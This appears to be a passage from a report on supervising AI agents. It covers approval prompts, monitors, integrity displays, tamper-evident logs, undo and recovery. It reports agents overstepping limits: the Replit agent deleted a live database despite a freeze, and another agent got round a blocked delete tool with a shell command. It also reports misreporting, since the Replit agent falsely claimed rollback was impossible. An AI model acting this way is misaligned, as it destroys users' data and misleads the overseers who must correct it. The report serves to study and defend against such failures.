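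A detailed prompt can mislead people if the monitor behind it is wrong. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations, and when it misses one, people see a reassuring screen. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement to link to its evidence and every gap in the evidence to be visible. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a summary is false.

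### Fewer decisions, better placed

Better prompts may not be enough, because supervising agents can make people worse at supervising them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of automation research to argue that people who hand over a task gradually lose the skill and awareness they need to correct it, and become least prepared to step in when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments and employers to rotate overseers and help them keep their skills. Their position paper doesn't measure how quickly people who supervise agents lose this skill and awareness, or how well the remedies work.

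Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code asks people for approval much less often. A second model checks tool calls that could do real damage and blocks those it judges dangerous. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls, so text planted in a web page or file doesn't reach it directly, and neither do the agent's explanations. When a call is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

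In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

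Auto mode relies on a model's judgement, so it can't give the guarantees of a fixed rule. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorize overwriting a project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode could be worse for people who actually check every action, and the company still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand. Even so, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August.

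There is some evidence that people examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. This doesn't show that they would catch an attack in a plan, since they may reject many plans just because they want a different design.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a tool that presents an agent's plan in separate parts, so that developers can question an assumption or add a test the result must pass. In an experiment with 16 developers, people reported more control than with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, and spent longer on the review. But reviewing plans can become a formality. Of ten practitioners the researchers interviewed beforehand, six skimmed or rushed plan reviews, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that an agent's repeated confirmations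 had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Approving a plan doesn't by itself limit the agent, because coding agents often depart from their plans. An enforcement point has to compare each later call with the approved plan, as ToolFence does.

Prompts are probably best reserved for questions that software can't answer, so that people see fewer of them and each has more at stake. Software can block a payment to an unlisted account, but the user may have to say whether their landlord really has a new account. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest sending a person the cases where their monitor lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

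Showing people fewer prompts won't help much if the prompts stay as uninformative as they are now. Only about 17% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

### Showing whether the system is intact

An approval prompt covers one action, but its risk may depend on everything the agent has already done and can still do. Parkinson and colleagues note that approval decisions rarely take account of the authority an agent already holds. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* calls for interfaces that tell human overseers the state of a system's integrity. For an invoice assistant, such a display might look like this:

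| Line in the display | Example | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Authority now held | Can read the invoices folder for another 12 minutes; cannot send mail or pay | The program that issues credentials |
| Untrusted sources read | One email from outside the company, at 10:42 | Integrity labels |
| Unverified components | The file server matches its pinned hash; a skill installed yesterday has no pin | Hash checks at loading |
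| Checks that failed | The signature on a supplier's price list did not match | The software that fetched the list |
| Checks that never ran | Nobody has reviewed the new skill together with the older ones | The operator's review records |

Each line reports a specific fact. A single green symbol would have the same problem as the padlock, because people could read it as a promise that the agent's next action is safe. The display also has to distinguish a check that never ran from one that passed, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does by reporting "unknown" separately from "allowed".

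Such a display is only as accurate as the checks behind it. A display that relied on coding agents' own install reports before the Plugin4Shell fixes would have shown a substituted plugin as verified. The software that draws the display should be separate from the model and from any web page the agent opens, or an attacker could imitate or change the display.

No published study seems to have tested a display like this with agent users, so it isn't known whether people would look at it or act on it. Some practitioners want more visibility. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.0% said they check an agent's logs or reasoning to understand what it did, and 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim. One interviewee said it was impossible to tell what an agent's helpers were actually doing.

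Provenance icons, which tell viewers that a photo or video carries a signed record of its origin, are a status display already in use. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, clearly separated from any weaker ones they also display. They recommend that these tools also consider showing where an image was edited, because a small correction and a replaced face could otherwise get the same label. In January 2026 they were still calling for display standards based on user research, so the best icon design remained an open question.

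People may mistake such an icon for proof that a picture is truthful, as they misread the padlock, or take its absence as a sign that a genuine picture is fake. The second mistake could be common, because most genuine pictures have no signed record.

An agent's display would have a similar problem with the web, because few pages are signed. The line about untrusted sources would almost always be showing, and people would soon stop noticing it. Highlighting changes may work better, such as the first outside text in a session that can also send mail, or a component whose hash no longer matches its pinned value.

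## Audit records, undo and recovery

Some mistakes will get past every prompt and display, so an agent's owner also needs a way to repair the damage. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier lists "How do we recover from an integrity breach?" among the open research questions. Undo and reboot, which he counts as integrity measures, work in simple cases but are harder to apply to an agent, because someone first has to find out what the agent did and when its state was last good. Undo also can't take back an email or a payment.

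### What a log has to contain

Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent has read the false bank details planted in the company wiki and paid the flour mill's invoice into a thief's account. A log that explains the payment needs at least these parts:

| Part | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The bakery's owner, through the purchasing agent | Whose authority the agent used |
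| Request | "Pay the mill's October invoice" | What the owner asked for |
| Data read | The invoice, and version 3 of a wiki page on bank details | What could have influenced the agent |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under the rule for supplier payments up to $2,000 | Which control let the payment through |
| Tool call | `pay`, with the account number and $1,200 | Exactly what the agent tried to do |
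| Result | Accepted by the bank, with a reference number | Whether it happened |

Without the record of what the agent read, the log would show only an authorized agent making a permitted payment. Surapani and colleagues warn that such links between data and actions are among the most resource-intensive things to record and search. A complete log also attracts thieves, because it may hold personal data and the full text of people's requests. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep some automatic record of events.

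### Detecting an altered entry

An attacker who has taken over an agent may want to erase the evidence. A hash chain makes this detectable by including each entry's predecessor in its hash:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*),

where *H* is a hash function and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Here is a chain of three entries, with short invented hashes:

| *i* | Entry | *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
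| 1 | Read the wiki page | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid $1,200 to the new account | b204 |
| 3 | Sent the receipt to the owner | 5f93 |

Suppose the thief changes "new account" to "usual account" in entry 2:

1. The checking software computes *H*(7c1e, altered entry 2) and gets e81a. The stored value is b204, so the check fails.
2. The thief replaces b204 with e81a. The software now computes *H*(e81a, entry 3) and gets 03d7 instead of 5f93, so the check fails at entry 3.
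3. The thief replaces 5f93 with 03d7 as well. The chain is now consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of 5f93 elsewhere can detect the change.

The log therefore has to be stored where the agent can't write to it, and its latest hash should be copied to separate storage that nobody can overwrite. That copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, because the shortened chain would still look valid on its own. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway keeps its chain on a separate machine from the agent. The chain's hashes cover digests of messages rather than the messages themselves, so an operator can erase someone's personal data without breaking the chain.

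A valid chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. An agent that uses a tool outside the gateway leaves no entry in the log. Signatures would show that someone used a particular key to approve a task, but Surapani and colleagues point out that cryptography can't show that the person intended a specific action the agent then took.

### The Replit deletion

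An agent's own account of events is no substitute for a log. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) and Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, give this sequence:

1. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.
2. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.
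3. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without permission.
4. It also said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.
5. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while SFist (2025) wrote that Replit confirmed restoring it from backup. In both accounts, the data came from a saved copy that the agent had wrongly said was gone, and the loss might have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already stated that rollbacks included database changes.

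The agent's account of panicking is also weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. It is more useful to know that the agent could delete the live database, because the freeze was an instruction it could ignore, not an access rule.

Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. But when the user publishes the app, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to the live one, including deleted columns and tables, so a user who publishes without checking could still lose live data.

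### 290 reports of damaged or exposed files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 agent programs; 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US vulnerability database. The researchers confirmed harm in 158 cases. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating its impact.

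The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. Many reports had more than one cause:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | A user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code |
| The harness | 218 | A rule blocked the built-in delete tool, so the agent deleted the file with a shell command |
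| The user's review | 105 (36%) | The user had approved everything in advance, or the prompt didn't show what the command would do |

Only 21 reports involved prompt injection. Ordinary mistakes were far more common, which supports Schneier's decision to count honest errors as integrity failures. In 28 cases, the agent's software had dropped the user's instructions while shortening a long conversation, so even a model that reliably follows instructions would not have followed them.

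Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks caused some permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. People report disasters more readily than uneventful sessions, so these figures don't measure how often agents damage files.

### A file system with undo

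The researchers built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's real files. Its main parts work like this:

- *Staging.* The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but YoloFS stores them separately until the user commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.
- *Snapshots.* After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, and the record of what it abandoned remains.
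- *Permission by path.* Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, whichever command it uses.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight.

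In the remaining three tasks, Claude Code accepted the damage as normal. One script copied a source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, which looked like part of publishing the program. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether users would notice. Approval fatigue makes it doubtful that they would, especially in a real project with thousands of files. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code.

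On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. YoloFS also barely slowed the computer. But it protects only local files, and would not have stopped an agent from deleting a database over the network.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions that change the outside world into three classes. Some of the examples in the table are from *Task-State Governance* (2026).

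| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action restores exactly the earlier state | Clearing a draft from a text field |
| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but another action makes the result acceptable | Following a mistaken notice with a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Completing a financial settlement, or leaking a password |

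Compensation comes from the saga, a 1987 database technique that *POLAR* (2026) traces into several recent agent systems. Each step is paired with one that compensates for it, and after a failure the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't get a visa appointment, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, though the traveller may still have to pay a cancellation fee.

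*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's principal must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post fails the last condition if an outsider has read it.

Two researchers sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes by how recoverable their actions are. Of the 203 tools outside the read-only class, 115 fell into the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original, and in 67 of the other 73 the researcher moved the tool to a less recoverable class. An operator who relies on such labels may therefore overestimate what is recoverable.

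In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs, the classes didn't reduce approval prompts compared with a simple rule that separates reading from writing, even though they could let an agent make recoverable changes without asking. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

### Snapshots, staging and delay

Restoring a damaged file from a snapshot also removes any changes people have made since the snapshot. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the saved version with the current one preserved edits to a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Restoring only part of a system can also leave its parts at different points in time. Replit warns in *Data recovery* that restoring a live database doesn't restore the app's code, so the user has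 to roll back both.

Restoring a checkpoint in Replit also returns the agent's memory to that moment, according to Neon, which supplies the database technology. If the rollback erases the agent's memory of sending a payment, the agent may send it again. The record of outside actions therefore has to survive the rollback, and the agent's software has to check it before repeating any action.

The saved copies also need protection from the agent. Programmers often rely on the version-control program Git, but it doesn't save files outside the project or files it has been set to ignore, and an agent can delete Git's history folder. A separate service is safer. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a law professor had asked Claude to renumber pages and it deleted a year of lecture notes. The professor recovered them through Dropbox.

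Staging leaves nothing to restore, because the real change hasn't happened yet. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to messages and other outside effects, which wait in an outbox until the system has checked the task as a whole. Suppose an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but Cordon can discard the message after tracing it back to the key.

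Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and without protection, prohibited effects went through in all of them. Their adaptations of existing defences stopped these effects in 14 workflows, and Cordon stopped them in all 45. The team chose the workflows and adapted the other defences themselves, so the comparison probably favours Cordon. Staging also makes recipients wait, and it doesn't work when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, such as the booking number for a flight.

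Delayed execution works well for deletions. In April 2026, an agent working for a customer of the hosting company Railway found an access token on the user's computer and deleted a live database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API the agent used carried them out immediately. The deletion also made the customer's backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API and the backups.

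A delay helps only if someone notices in time. In the study of 290 reports, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed later and 8% never did. A delay also keeps data that its owner may have good reason to destroy quickly, such as a file of passwords uploaded by mistake.

### Repairing an agent's memory

After an attack, false information may remain in an agent's memory, but clearing the memory would also remove everything useful. Restoring a snapshot from before the attack would keep the useful information saved by then, but the operator has to know when the attack began. If it began before the oldest snapshot, no clean copy is left.

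Provenance records allow a narrower repair. Suppose the bakery's agent has stored the following:

| Item | Content | Made from | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The mill delivers on Tuesdays | The mill's signed price list | Keep |
| B | The mill's "new" bank details | The planted wiki page | Delete |
| C | A summary of the mill's delivery day and bank details | A and B | Write again from A |
| D | The owner prefers rye flour | The owner's message | Keep |
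| E | A record of the $1,200 payment | C | Keep, and ask the bank to recover the money |

The software starts at B and follows the links forward to C and E. For this reason, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. When someone finds a bad record, they can follow the links to a limited list of actions to compensate for.

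How well the repair works depends on which links the software records. If it records links only for copied text, it will miss an item that B influenced indirectly. If it links each new item to everything the agent had read, it will miss less but may mark most of a long session for removal, because the links spread much as integrity labels do. Few designs offer even a crude version of this repair; only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined included any way to roll back.
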